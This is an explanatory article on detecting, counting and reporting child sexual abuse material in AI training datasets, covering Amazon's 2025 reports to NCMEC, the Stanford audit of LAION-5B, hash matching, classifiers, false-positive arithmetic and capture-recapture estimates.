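Bloomberg's story could also be misread to mean that everything Amazon reported was child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Star carried the story under a headline that Amazon had found a "high volume" of CSAM in its training data, and Pfefferkorn's letter to NCMEC at first described every report as known CSAM. A day later, Pfefferkorn added that many of the reports apparently didn't involve CSAM. NCMEC had learned about the false positives only that month, because the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes.

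Amazon (2026) gave the final numbers in an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025. After human review, it concluded that 4,376 were confirmed CSAM and the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives, and it retracted its reports of the false positives.

So there were about 250 false alarms for every true find, and precision was 0.4%. The scan's false positive rate was nevertheless low. Amazon wrote in its transparency report only that it scanned "billions" of items, but if that means at least two billion, fewer than 0.06% of the harmless ones set off an alarm. Real CSAM was so rare, at no more than about two items per million, that false alarms far outnumbered true finds even at this low rate, as in the example of 100 bicycles among 10 million photographs.

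Amazon's loose threshold was sensible for cleaning a training set but a bad choice for filing reports with a body that passes them to the police. Losing a million harmless items out of billions makes practically no difference to a developer, and the setting may well have caught altered copies that a stricter one would have missed.

Amazon could have removed everything above the loose threshold and reported only what people had confirmed. It already had human reviewers verify hash matches in Amazon Photos, its storage service for customers, which reported 21,437 images in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, published after NCMEC updated Grassley in August 2026, Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it reports them.

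Neither the letter nor the transparency report specifies the kind of hash, the list or the threshold Amazon used, so how much it missed is still unknown. The 4,376 confirmed items are therefore a minimum for what Amazon had collected.

It would also be wrong to conclude from the affair that AI-generated CSAM hardly exists. In January, Pfefferkorn took the news to mean that reports of such material were "very low-volume". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has since broken down all 1.5 million AI-related reports from 2025:

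| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate it | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | over 3,000 |
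| Some link to AI, but too little information to classify | over 133,000 |

Only 7,000 reports fall in the narrowest category, which fits Pfefferkorn's reading. But adding the attempts and the use of AI tools on existing abuse images brings the total to more than 182,000. Although company labels made the problem look larger in one respect, they also undercounted AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff identified over 158,000 AI-generated images and videos between 2023 and 2025, while companies had labelled only about 11,000 as such.

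Report counts were unreliable well before this. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) examined what US internet platforms disclose about child sexual exploitation and found that about half published meaningful and reasonably accurate figures. The rest published nothing or had severe problems with their data.

### What a clean result proves

If a scan finds nothing, the auditor knows only that no file matched that list, on that date, with that kind of hash and at that threshold. Any of these conditions can cause the scan to miss illegal images.

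Lists of known illegal images always lag behind the images in circulation. Companies sent NCMEC 13.9 million unique images in 2025, more than the number of hashes on the list it shares. Many of those images were probably not illegal, but analysts must review each illegal one several times before it is listed. Other hotlines keep their own lists, so a dataset with no matches on NCMEC's list may still contain images that C3P or the IWF has listed. A developer that scanned its data only in 2023 would have missed any images that hotlines listed afterwards.

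The kind of hash can change a scan's result even when the list stays the same. A scan with cryptographic hashes could find no matches in a dataset full of re-encoded copies of listed images. With perceptual hashes, the result depends on the matching threshold, and a scan with very few false positives may just have used a strict one.

Companies' statements about CSAM in their training data are hard to compare without knowing how strict their matching was and how long their lists were. Anthropic said it had reported no CSAM from its training data, while Amazon confirmed 4,376 items. Anthropic's data may have been cleaner, its matching may have been stricter, or it may have used a shorter list.

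Matching also can't find new abuse images, or old ones that no hotline has assessed. A looser threshold doesn't help, because the list has no similar images to match them against.

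## Searching for illegal material that is on no list

To find an abuse image that no hotline has assessed, an auditor needs a method that analyzes the picture itself, its resemblance to confirmed images, or the words and website around it. These methods only flag suspected images, which a hotline then has to confirm.

### What classifiers learn

A CSAM classifier is trained on labelled sets of confirmed abuse images and harmless pictures until it gives high scores to the abuse images and low scores to the harmless ones. It can then score a picture that nobody has assessed before.

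Very few organisations are legally allowed to hold the abuse images, so very few can build such a tool. The IWF, a charity, has legal permission to keep this material and has spent many years helping technology companies develop and train safety tools, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026).

A classifier usually does worse on kinds of images that were rare in its training data. That could be one reason the main signal in OpenAI's classifier missed a larger share of the test images tagged as showing Black people. Some pictures also don't contain enough information to show whether a person is 17 or 19, and more training can't fix that.

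A developer without access to illegal images can combine two classifiers trained on legal images. One estimates whether a picture shows a child, the other estimates whether it is sexual, and the software flags pictures that score high on both.

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), from the Polish research institute NASK, compared three designs for the sexual-content part. One network classified the whole picture, another located people first, and a third looked for private body parts. The test pictures came from an online tool for reporting illicit content. The whole-picture network did best, with 90.17% accuracy, after the team added neutral pictures and adult pornography to its training set. The other two designs weren't reliable enough to use alone, but the team thought they could help as parts of a larger system.

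Accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide to how well the classifier will work on web data. If 3,000 images in 5 billion are illegal, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99994% accurate.

Detecting children is also difficult. The best child detector that Creţu and colleagues tested found 93.9% of the images that showed children but also flagged 35.0% of those that didn't. If that error rate held for pornography, the detector would wrongly flag about 61 million of the roughly 175 million LAION-5B entries tagged as sexual.

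When an image must trigger two detectors to be flagged, the search misses anything that either one misses. If one detector finds 94% of its targets, the other finds 90%, and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 85%. The pair will tend to miss abuse that involves no nudity, and it may flag a family photograph of a toddler in the bath.

### Why false alarms swamp a good classifier

Suppose a dataset of 5 billion images contains 3,000 illegal ones, and a classifier has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 2,970 of the illegal images, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 4,999,997,000, or about 5 million false positives. Precision is 2,970 / (2,970 + 5,000,000), or about 0.06%.

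A reviewer would therefore have to look at almost 1,700 harmless pictures for every illegal one. At five seconds a picture, one person would need nearly four years of full-time work. Improving recall to 100% would add only 30 finds and barely change the precision, whereas a lower false positive rate makes a large difference:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000,000 | 0.06% |
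| 0.01% | 500,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 5.6% |
| 0.0001% | 5,000 | 37% |

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.7 million. Even showing that a classifier had reached that level would be hard, because a tester would need to run it on about 5 million harmless pictures without a single false alarm to be 95% confident.

Figures from live services suggest that false positive rates well below 0.1% are possible. Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports that its customers processed 415.3 billion files that year and found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, about 13 per million. If the 5.3 million include every false alarm, the false positive rate was at most 0.0013%. Many of the files may have gone through hash matching only, so this rate isn't a measurement of Thorn's classifier. Even a rate of 0.0013% would give about 65,000 false alarms in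 the 5-billion-image dataset.

A developer who only wants a clean dataset could delete all 5 million flagged images, much as Amazon removed all its matches, though this would probably affect ordinary pictures of children most. Someone who has to count or report illegal images needs to search parts of the dataset where those images are more common.

### Searching around confirmed images

Embedding search starts from an image that a hotline has confirmed as illegal. Software lists the k dataset entries whose embeddings are closest to that image's embedding, a method called k-nearest-neighbour search. In his interview with Hendrix, Thiel compared it to a reverse image search that looks for pictures with a similar theme instead of a near-identical appearance. LAION had published embeddings for its dataset, so an auditor could run the search without downloading any pictures.

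The method suits abuse images because they often belong to series. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that related images of the same victims lay close together in LAION-5B. If a hotline has listed only some pictures from a series, an auditor can use them to find the rest.

The search returns its k results whether or not anything in the dataset is similar, so every result needs checking. Many results may be legal adult pornography, since two pictures can have nearly the same theme even if only one shows a minor. Embedding search is also likely to miss abuse that looks unlike any of the confirmed examples. If a hotline's list has few images of some group of victims, the search will have few starting points for finding more such images.

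### Captions and websites

A caption filter looks for particular words in the text beside a picture. This takes little computation because the software doesn't process the picture itself. But the filter can miss illegal pictures if the text is bland, misleading or in a language it doesn't cover. It can also remove harmless pictures, such as a courthouse photograph from a news story about an abuse trial.

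A domain filter removes every entry from websites on a blocklist or in an unwanted category. Blocking a single site or category can remove millions of entries, including images that no classifier would have recognised. But the filter can't find an illegal image on a mostly legitimate site. The Stanford Internet Observatory traced known CSAM in LAION-5B to mainstream social media as well as adult sites, and few developers would exclude all of social media.

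Filtered datasets can still contain a great deal of material from sites that a domain filter would remove. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. CommonPool is part of DataComp, a benchmark on which researchers compete to build better data filters. CommonPool's creators had already run software to remove sexual images and text.

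The audit team submitted 100,000 randomly chosen websites to a categorisation service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The service categorised about 94% of them, and those sites supplied roughly 400,000 of the pairs. Of these, 4,104 pairs, or about 1%, came from sites that Cloudflare labelled as containing pornography, nudity, extremism or violence. If the sample represents all of CommonPool, the full dataset has about 130 million such pairs.

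CLIP filtering, which keeps pairs whose image and caption match, didn't help much. It kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs (25%), compared with 30% of all pairs.

Hong and colleagues then read the captions of the flagged pairs and found sexually explicit text in 211, about 5%. Site labels and captions therefore identify very different sets of entries, since an explicit picture can have an ordinary caption and a site with adult content can also host ordinary pictures. Five of the explicit captions suggested that the person shown was young, and the team chose not to view those images. The 130 million is an estimate of entries from certain kinds of website, and nobody knows how many of them are sexual, let alone illegal.

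### Filtering text

Developers of language models use similar filters on text. US federal law defines CSAM as visual, so in the United States these filters mostly remove unwanted text, much of it legal. Links are an exception, because those in a text dataset can lead to illegal images.

A word blocklist removes pages that contain listed terms. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it misses descriptions that use other words. It can also remove sex education, medical advice and survivors' accounts of abuse. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that the blocklist used for C4, a widely used text dataset, disproportionately removed text mentioning marginalised groups.

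A text classifier scores a whole passage, so it can use context that a word list ignores. With suitable training, it could distinguish a court report from a sexual story that uses many of the same words. Its mistakes are harder to predict than a word list's, because they depend on the training examples its developers chose.

Quality classifiers have a different purpose and can't replace a content filter, because well-written text can still describe abuse. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 learned to recognise text resembling sources such as Wikipedia. Later research, which Hong and colleagues cite, found that it gave higher ratings to writing from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

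### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

Thiel's 2023 audit of LAION-5B combined most of these methods. It began when Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Thiel he had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation.

According to 404 Media, somebody had already flagged a similar entry in August 2022 to Hugging Face, a platform that hosted the dataset. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been discussing at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, however, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none. Few of those involved could legally open the images to check.

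Thiel started work in September 2023. His team first sent a sample based on the tip to PhotoDNA for a remote check, which found no matches. Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel then designed a process to find individual illegal images in large databases.

Checking all 5.85 billion addresses would have taken 37 years at the service's default limit of about five requests a second. The team instead began with images that LAION's classifier had already tagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and it also used keywords to choose samples. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the dataset.

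PhotoDNA checked the selected addresses, and C3P's analysts reviewed the matches. In one segment of the part of LAION-5B with non-English captions, the first pass produced 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

The team then ran an embedding search around each of the 27 matches, which gave 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, showing 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. The second pass raised the number of matches in this segment from 27 to 115.

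Of the 1,954 neighbours that were still online, 88 were matches, or about 4.5%. Across LAION-5B, the audit's final total is less than one suspected image per million. If the classifier from the earlier example ran on those neighbours, it would find about 87 of the 88 matches and raise only two false alarms. It would probably make more mistakes on pictures that resemble abuse images so closely, but even with a false positive rate of 5%, nearly half of its flags would be correct.

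All 88 were already on a hash list, so PhotoDNA could have matched them in the first pass if the team's initial selection had included them. At this stage, embedding search had found material that LAION's safety scores missed, but it had not yet found any unlisted material.

To look for unlisted images, the team ran Thorn's CSAM classifier in a temporary cloud environment on images that PhotoDNA had not matched, then sent the URLs of the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Thiel reports that the audit found "many new candidates" that outside parties later verified.

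NCMEC also gave the team a list of cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata. This check misses altered copies, but it can identify an illegal image even after its link has died.

In total, the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms, because C3P confirmed matches only where possible, and nobody can review a picture that has disappeared from the web. The 1,008 included some duplicate images. Thiel's report calls the amount of material it detected "a significant undercount".

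The audit covered only LAION-5B, so, as Fortune points out, other public datasets may contain such images too.

### Why LAION's own filters missed the images

LAION knew about the risk. 404 Media found a 2021 message in which its lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to eliminate such images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION later described its filters as rigorous. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he was unaware of any CSAM in LAION-5B, although he had not reviewed the data in great depth.

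The filter for illegal content used CLIP to compare pictures with a list of words for things LAION didn't want. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the words made sense and others didn't. One was a legal term about age, which a model like CLIP is unlikely to recognise because it learns from captions written by ordinary people, who rarely use such terms to describe pictures.

The larger mistake was that LAION didn't check its images against hotlines' lists. Stanford found most of its cases with hash matching, so LAION could probably have caught many of the same images before release. Thiel said that with help from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have removed "100% of all known samples" while assembling the dataset, but that is too optimistic because perceptual hashes miss heavily altered copies and hotlines keep adding images to their lists.

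LAION's separate classifier for sexual content had marked most of the CSAM that Stanford found as unsafe, although that partly reflects where the team looked first. LAION had tagged those images but left them in the dataset, and it had no reliable check for whether the people in them were children. Removing every tagged image would still have left some CSAM, since Hong and colleagues note that the classifier had missed some of the confirmed images.

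Thiel still gave LAION credit for publishing the scores, which made the audit much easier and let developers leave sexual images out of their training data. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad selection that included such images.

### New and AI-generated images

Hotlines can't list an image before they have seen it, and image generators can produce new ones very quickly. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That is 40% more than the 4,512 reported for all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

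The IWF's larger published figure for 2025, 8,029, includes 3,443 videos, so it isn't comparable with the 6,310 images. All of these figures count only what reached the IWF's analysts, so none of them estimates how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The IWF says AI-generated material is still a fairly small share of the abuse imagery it handles.

Some of the new images show real children. Report Remove, a service that lets children in the UK report sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that the children believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

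LAION released its dataset in 2022, before most AI-generated CSAM existed. The IWF finds this material on mainstream platforms as well as on the dark web, so a crawl from 2026 is likely to contain more of it. Hash matching alone would therefore probably miss a larger share of the illegal images in a new dataset than in an old one.

Classifiers may work better on realistic AI images, because these look very much like the photographs the classifiers were trained on. IWF analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the event never happened. Generated images used to look overly polished, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts could no longer rely on this to identify them in 2025.

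A developer removing CSAM from a dataset in the UK doesn't need to know whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated, because both are illegal there. Police need to identify the photographs, since these may show children who are still in danger. A classifier that detects abuse images well may be no use for telling the two kinds apart.

Developers also can't assume that a classifier's recall on older photographs will hold for generated images. They would need to test it on recent confirmed examples, so they again depend on hotlines and the few other bodies that may legally keep such material.

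## Estimating how much an audit missed

The Stanford audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in LAION-5B, and Thiel thought the dataset might hold several times as many as his team had found. When LAION rechecked the dataset in 2024, it matched 2,236 entries and argued that the true number was no higher. Judging between these estimates requires knowing what each search could have missed.

### Why both searches undercounted

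The Stanford report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), gave four reasons for its undercount: hotlines' lists were incomplete, some images had gone offline, the team had no access to LAION's original copies, and the classifiers that labelled images as unsafe were not very accurate.

Dead links are the easiest of these to correct for. About 30% of the addresses Thiel's team checked no longer worked, so the team could test only about 70% of the pictures it had selected. If illegal images disappeared at the same rate as other images, the full number would be about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what the team found by fetching pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that he expected abuse images to disappear faster than most. If half of them had disappeared, the full number would be twice what the team found this way.

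Correcting for the narrowed search is harder. The team examined about 32 million of the 5.85 billion entries, chosen because they seemed likely to include CSAM. Scaling up the 3,226 instances in proportion would give about 590,000, but that assumes illegal images are as common in the unexamined entries as in those examined, which LAION had tagged as sexual.

LAION's recheck covered the whole dataset, and most of its matches had high scores for unsafe content, so Stanford's selection probably missed few exact copies of listed images. But the selection was not perfect, since LAION noted in its log of the recheck that 92 samples from Thiel scored lower than the rest. Abuse images that no hotline has listed might also be spread differently across the dataset.

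LAION's recheck had a different weakness. In early 2023, LAION had computed cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images to protect users from tampered files. A year later it compared these with hashes from C3P, the IWF and Stanford:

| Source | Hashes supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each entry once | | 2,236 |

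This method worked even for links that had died since early 2023, but it missed listed images that a website had resized or re-encoded.

At least 1,400 of Stanford's 3,114 hashes matched nothing, and LAION doesn't explain why. Websites may have re-encoded some of the pictures between early 2023 and the Stanford audit that autumn, which would have changed their hashes. Other hashes may have come from pictures outside the dataset.

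The table also shows how much a count depends on the choice of list. C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced more than 60 times as many matches. If LAION had worked only with the IWF, it would have found 18 links. One reason for the difference may be that C3P runs Project Arachnid, which searches the web for copies of known images, so its list may include more of the exact files that websites store.

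NCMEC, the US hotline, was not among LAION's partners for the recheck. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had filtered one of its datasets for CSAM. A LAION member replied that they didn't believe LAION had access to all of NCMEC's hashes.

Thiel told Hendrix that any total also varies because some pictures show people whose age is unclear. One auditor could count these as suspected CSAM while another left them out, and a longer hash list wouldn't settle who was right.

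### The dispute over LAION's upper bound

Thiel estimated that the real amount of CSAM in LAION-5B was at least 30% larger than what his team could analyse, because of dead links. His "gut feeling" was that it could be two to five times larger. He didn't say whether his baseline was the 1,008 instances that outside experts had validated, which would give a total of about 2,000 to 5,000, or all 3,226 suspected instances, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000.

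LAION called its 2,236 matches a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM that the IWF and C3P knew about in July 2024. It reasoned that hotlines constantly work to have known images removed, so many of the matched links must be dead. Stanford had validated 1,008 links as live, and LAION inferred that the other 1,228 were very likely dead. It concluded that the number of suspected links was around one or two thousand, "and not larger".

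This reasoning best fits the narrow question of how many links to listed images still worked in 2024. It doesn't cover copies that developers had already downloaded. The inference about the 1,228 links is also weak, because Stanford examined only about half a percent of the dataset. Some of those links may have been live but unchecked.

Later in the same post, LAION dropped the qualification about its partners' knowledge and described 2,236 as an upper boundary for suspected CSAM in the original dataset. That doesn't follow, because the lists contain only images that somebody had already found, and exact matching misses altered copies even of those. The figure is better understood as a minimum for the suspected CSAM the dataset linked to, barring errors in the lists.

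LAION was right to reject simple extrapolation from the Stanford count. But LAION and Stanford disagreed less than LAION's wording suggests, because the Stanford report claimed only that a copy of the dataset downloaded in late 2023 would contain "thousands" of illegal images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements when it released the cleaned version.

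### An estimate from two overlapping lists

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a pond without catching them all. They might catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If a second catch of 80 fish includes 20 marked ones, then the first 100 were probably about a quarter of all the fish, which gives an estimated total of 400. In general, if the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂, and m fish appear in both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

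Two sets of hash matches can serve as the two catches. The estimate below is a rough calculation from LAION's published counts, not a figure from LAION or Thiel.

C3P's hashes matched 1,129 entries and Stanford's matched 1,714. LAION didn't publish how many entries both matched, but its totals put the number between 607 and 625. The three sources' matches, including 18 from the IWF, add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the 2,236 distinct entries. If none of the IWF's 18 matches appeared in the other two sets, C3P and Stanford shared 625 entries. If all 18 appeared in at least one of those sets, C3P and Stanford shared 607.

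With an overlap of 625, the estimated total is 1,129 × 1,714 / 625, or about 3,100. With an overlap of 607, it is about 3,200. Roughly 900 illegal entries would then have matched neither set of hashes.

The formula assumes that being in one set doesn't make an entry more likely to be in the other, which isn't true here. C3P's analysts reviewed Stanford's matches, and LAION says that Stanford used the same C3P information. A widely circulated image is also more likely to have reached every hotline. All of this makes the overlap larger than chance would, and a larger overlap gives a lower estimate. If independent sets of the same sizes would have shared only 400 entries, the total would be about 4,800.

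Two features of the Stanford data could make the estimate too high instead. The team used a classifier to look for images that PhotoDNA had not matched, which would reduce the overlap with a hotline's list. Some of its suspected images may also have been legal, since outside experts didn't validate them all. But Stanford found most of its cases through hash matching, so the shared sources probably lower the estimate more than these features raise it. It seems safer to treat 3,100 as a rough minimum than as a best guess.

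That figure is about three times the 1,008 validated instances, which puts it within Thiel's range if he started from the smaller number. This supports his guess only weakly, because the calculation uses his own team's hashes.

Capture-recapture also can't count anything that had no chance of appearing in either set. Fish small enough to slip through the net never turn up in either catch, so the estimate leaves them out. The same is true of an abuse image that no hotline has assessed and that doesn't resemble any confirmed one. A third or fourth hash list would improve the estimate for images that hotlines might know about, but not for the rest.

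### Comparing rates across datasets

LAION's 2,236 matches amount to about one entry in 2.6 million. C3P checked NudeNet, a collection of nude images, in 2025 and found a rate of about one in 1,000. That is some 2,500 times higher, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the two checks counted.

NudeNet consists mainly of sexual images, whereas LAION-5B covers almost every kind of image on the web. Nearly all of LAION's matches seem to have come from the 176 million or so entries with high scores for sexual content. About one in 79,000 of those entries was a match.

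The NudeNet total also covers more than known images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported about 120 pictures of known victims, or about one in 5,800 images in the dataset. This is the closest equivalent to a count of hash-list matches, although the two categories aren't identical. By this measure, NudeNet's rate was roughly 13 times that of the sexual part of LAION-5B. The remaining difference could be due to NudeNet's sources, C3P's method, or both, since that method could catch copies that the exact hashes used on LAION-5B missed.

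Rates also depend on whether an auditor counts links or distinct images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. Some of Stanford's matches were also duplicates. A developer who wants a legal dataset needs to remove every copy, but a count of links can overstate how many distinct images of abuse the dataset contains.

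Amazon's count was far larger than any of these, but nearly all of it was false positives. The 4,376 items that Amazon confirmed are less than twice LAION's total. The larger count had "stunned" child-safety experts whom Bloomberg interviewed, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

Several things could explain why Amazon still found more than LAION did. It scanned files it had already collected, so dead links didn't limit the search, and its reports covered videos as well as images. Its loose matching threshold probably also caught altered copies. Amazon may also have scanned more data. If it scanned about 11 billion items, its rate would equal LAION-5B's, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without knowing how many items it scanned.

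Other companies' figures are even harder to interpret. These companies sent NCMEC at least 12,000 reports about training data in 2025, more than Amazon's confirmed total, but the reports cover an unspecified amount of data, and some may be false positives like Amazon's.

The rate found in one dataset can suggest what to expect in a similar one. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. At LAION-5B's rate, CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs would include about 4,900 links to images on hotlines' lists. The real number is probably lower because CommonPool's creators filtered it for sexual content, but only a check against those lists could confirm that.

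### What a random sample can show

When the target is common, an auditor can estimate what a filter missed by having people label a random sample. Creţu and colleagues did this for ordinary pictures of children in LAION-Face, a set of about 34.3 million images. In a small labelled sample, 11.9% of the images showed children, and the team's detector found 87.3% of those. Multiplying 34.3 million by 11.9%, and then by the 12.7% that the detector missed, gives about 519,000 pictures of children left after filtering.

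The same approach requires a very large sample when the target is as rare as CSAM. A random sample of 2,000 images from LAION-5B would almost certainly contain no illegal ones, and a sample of that size from a dataset with 100 times as much CSAM would usually contain none either.

If an auditor reviews n random images and finds none that are illegal, they can be 95% confident that the illegal share of the dataset is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of the dataset is illegal, the chance that n random images include no illegal ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

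| Random images reviewed, none illegal | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit for all of LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.8 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 18,000 |
| 7.8 million | 1 in 2.6 million | 2,250 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 180 |

To show that LAION-5B had no more illegal images than LAION counted, reviewers would have to check 7.8 million random images and find no illegal ones. At five seconds an image, that is about six years of full-time work for one person, who would need legal authority to view any illegal images found. The test would probably fail even if LAION's count were exactly right, because a sample of that size would include three illegal images on average.

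Measuring the rate takes even more work than setting a limit on it. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of finds, so an estimate accurate to within 10% needs nearly 400 finds. At a rate of one in 2.6 million, that means reviewing about a billion images. A dataset like NudeNet is much easier to assess, because a random sample of 3,000 of its images would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of those C3P identified.

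Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily where they expect to find illegal images, but this leaves the rest of the dataset poorly covered. About 97% of LAION-5B's entries have no tag for sexual content. If reviewers looked at a million random pictures from those entries and found nothing illegal, that portion could still contain up to 17,000 illegal images, far more than anyone has found in the whole dataset.

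*MONET* reports a much smaller check of its text-to-image dataset, done after filtering. An inspection of the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of sexual or otherwise unsafe images found nothing else harmful, and the paper takes this as support for its filters. The check is better evidence than inspecting the same number of random images, because any harmful images the filters missed were most likely to be among these neighbours. But the rule of three requires a random sample, so the check sets no upper limit on how many harmful images remain among the dataset's 118.6 million.

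Software could do some of the checking in a random sample. At five requests a second, PhotoDNA could check 7.8 million random addresses in about 18 days, and analysts would need to view only the matches. Such a test could have put an upper limit on the number of listed images in the parts of LAION-5B that Stanford didn't search, at least among links that still worked. People with legal authority would still have to view the sampled images to find unlisted ones.

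## Removing, reporting and republishing

After an audit finds illegal images, the developer usually isolates, reports and deletes them, and looks for other copies. It can safely republish the dataset or resume training only after completing these steps.

Isolating a file means moving it to storage that the training software can't read and very few people can open. US providers need storage like this anyway, because they must preserve the material in their reports for a year. A publisher of links has no images to isolate, so it has to take the whole list offline. On 19 December 2023, as soon as it heard about Stanford's audit, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the derived datasets it knew of, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

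### What investigators need from a report

The image on a developer's disk is a copy, and the original may still be online. LAION found it worrying that about 1,000 links to known abuse images still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset. Thiel suggested to Hendrix that the links still worked because many platforms check images against hash lists only at upload, so they miss images that users posted before the checks began or that hotlines listed after the upload. A dataset audit can therefore find images that the host's checks missed.

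Reporting an image helps only if the report includes its web address, because NCMEC can then ask the host to remove it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and hosts took an average of 2.6 days to act. The host may also have the uploader's account details, which a developer that scraped the image would not have. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" when it gives police enough information to act on, which usually means user details, the imagery and a possible location.

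Amazon's reports about its training data contained almost none of this, not even the matched files or their hashes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports from 2025. McNulty said in the Bloomberg story that The Star carried that other companies' AI-related reports had included details NCMEC could pass to police.

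In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it didn't have the information because of the "third-party nature of the scanned data." It said it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024, when it set up a separate channel to keep these reports from diluting its others. Amazon did not explain to Bloomberg how it had obtained the data. NCMEC told Senator Grassley that an Amazon representative had given another reason: the company had designed its systems "not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

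Both explanations could be true, but Amazon later traced at least some of the images. In April 2026, Amazon told Grassley that it had identified web addresses "where available" for the 4,376 items it had confirmed as CSAM, and had given the addresses to NCMEC. It didn't say how many it had found. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the company had changed its reports to include source addresses, file names, the files themselves and other context.

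The law had allowed Amazon to leave all this out, and Pfefferkorn notes that the reporting form has no specific field for a perceptual hash or a PhotoDNA match.

A developer can't reliably reconstruct an image's origin years later, so its pipeline has to record the origin when it downloads or buys the file. Judging by what NCMEC found missing from Amazon's reports, a useful record would answer roughly these questions:

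| Question | What the pipeline has to keep |
|---|---|
| Where is the original? | The address of the image and of the page that displayed it |
| When was it there? | The date of the download or web crawl |
| Who supplied it? | The name of any data vendor, and the vendor's own reference for the file |
| Which image is it? | The original file, its name and its cryptographic hash |
| Where are the other copies? | A list of the backups, derived datasets and training runs that included it |

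The record in the last row mainly helps the developer, which otherwise can't tell whether it has deleted every copy or which of its models trained on the image. Most of the record is a few lines of text per file, so it takes up much less space than the pictures. But developers that buy data can keep the record only if their suppliers pass the information on. Developers also need to restrict access to the records of confirmed matches.

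LAION-5B kept the most important part of this record, because every entry included the image's address.

### The dispute over disclosure

LAION says Stanford did not warn it about the audit, and that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before Stanford published them. It argues that Stanford should have followed the usual practice in computer security, where researchers tell an organisation about a problem privately and give it time to respond before they go public. LAION also says Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months while people could still download the dataset.

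LAION's quick response supports its complaint. It withdrew the dataset as soon as it heard, so an earlier warning could have stopped new downloads sooner. A general warning would have been enough, so Stanford wouldn't have had to share the list of links.

Stanford had some reason, however, to doubt that a private warning would work. Thiel told Hendrix that the person whose tip led to the audit had been unable to get anyone to act. The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote in its announcement that it had reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, but it didn't mention contacting LAION or give a reason for not doing so.

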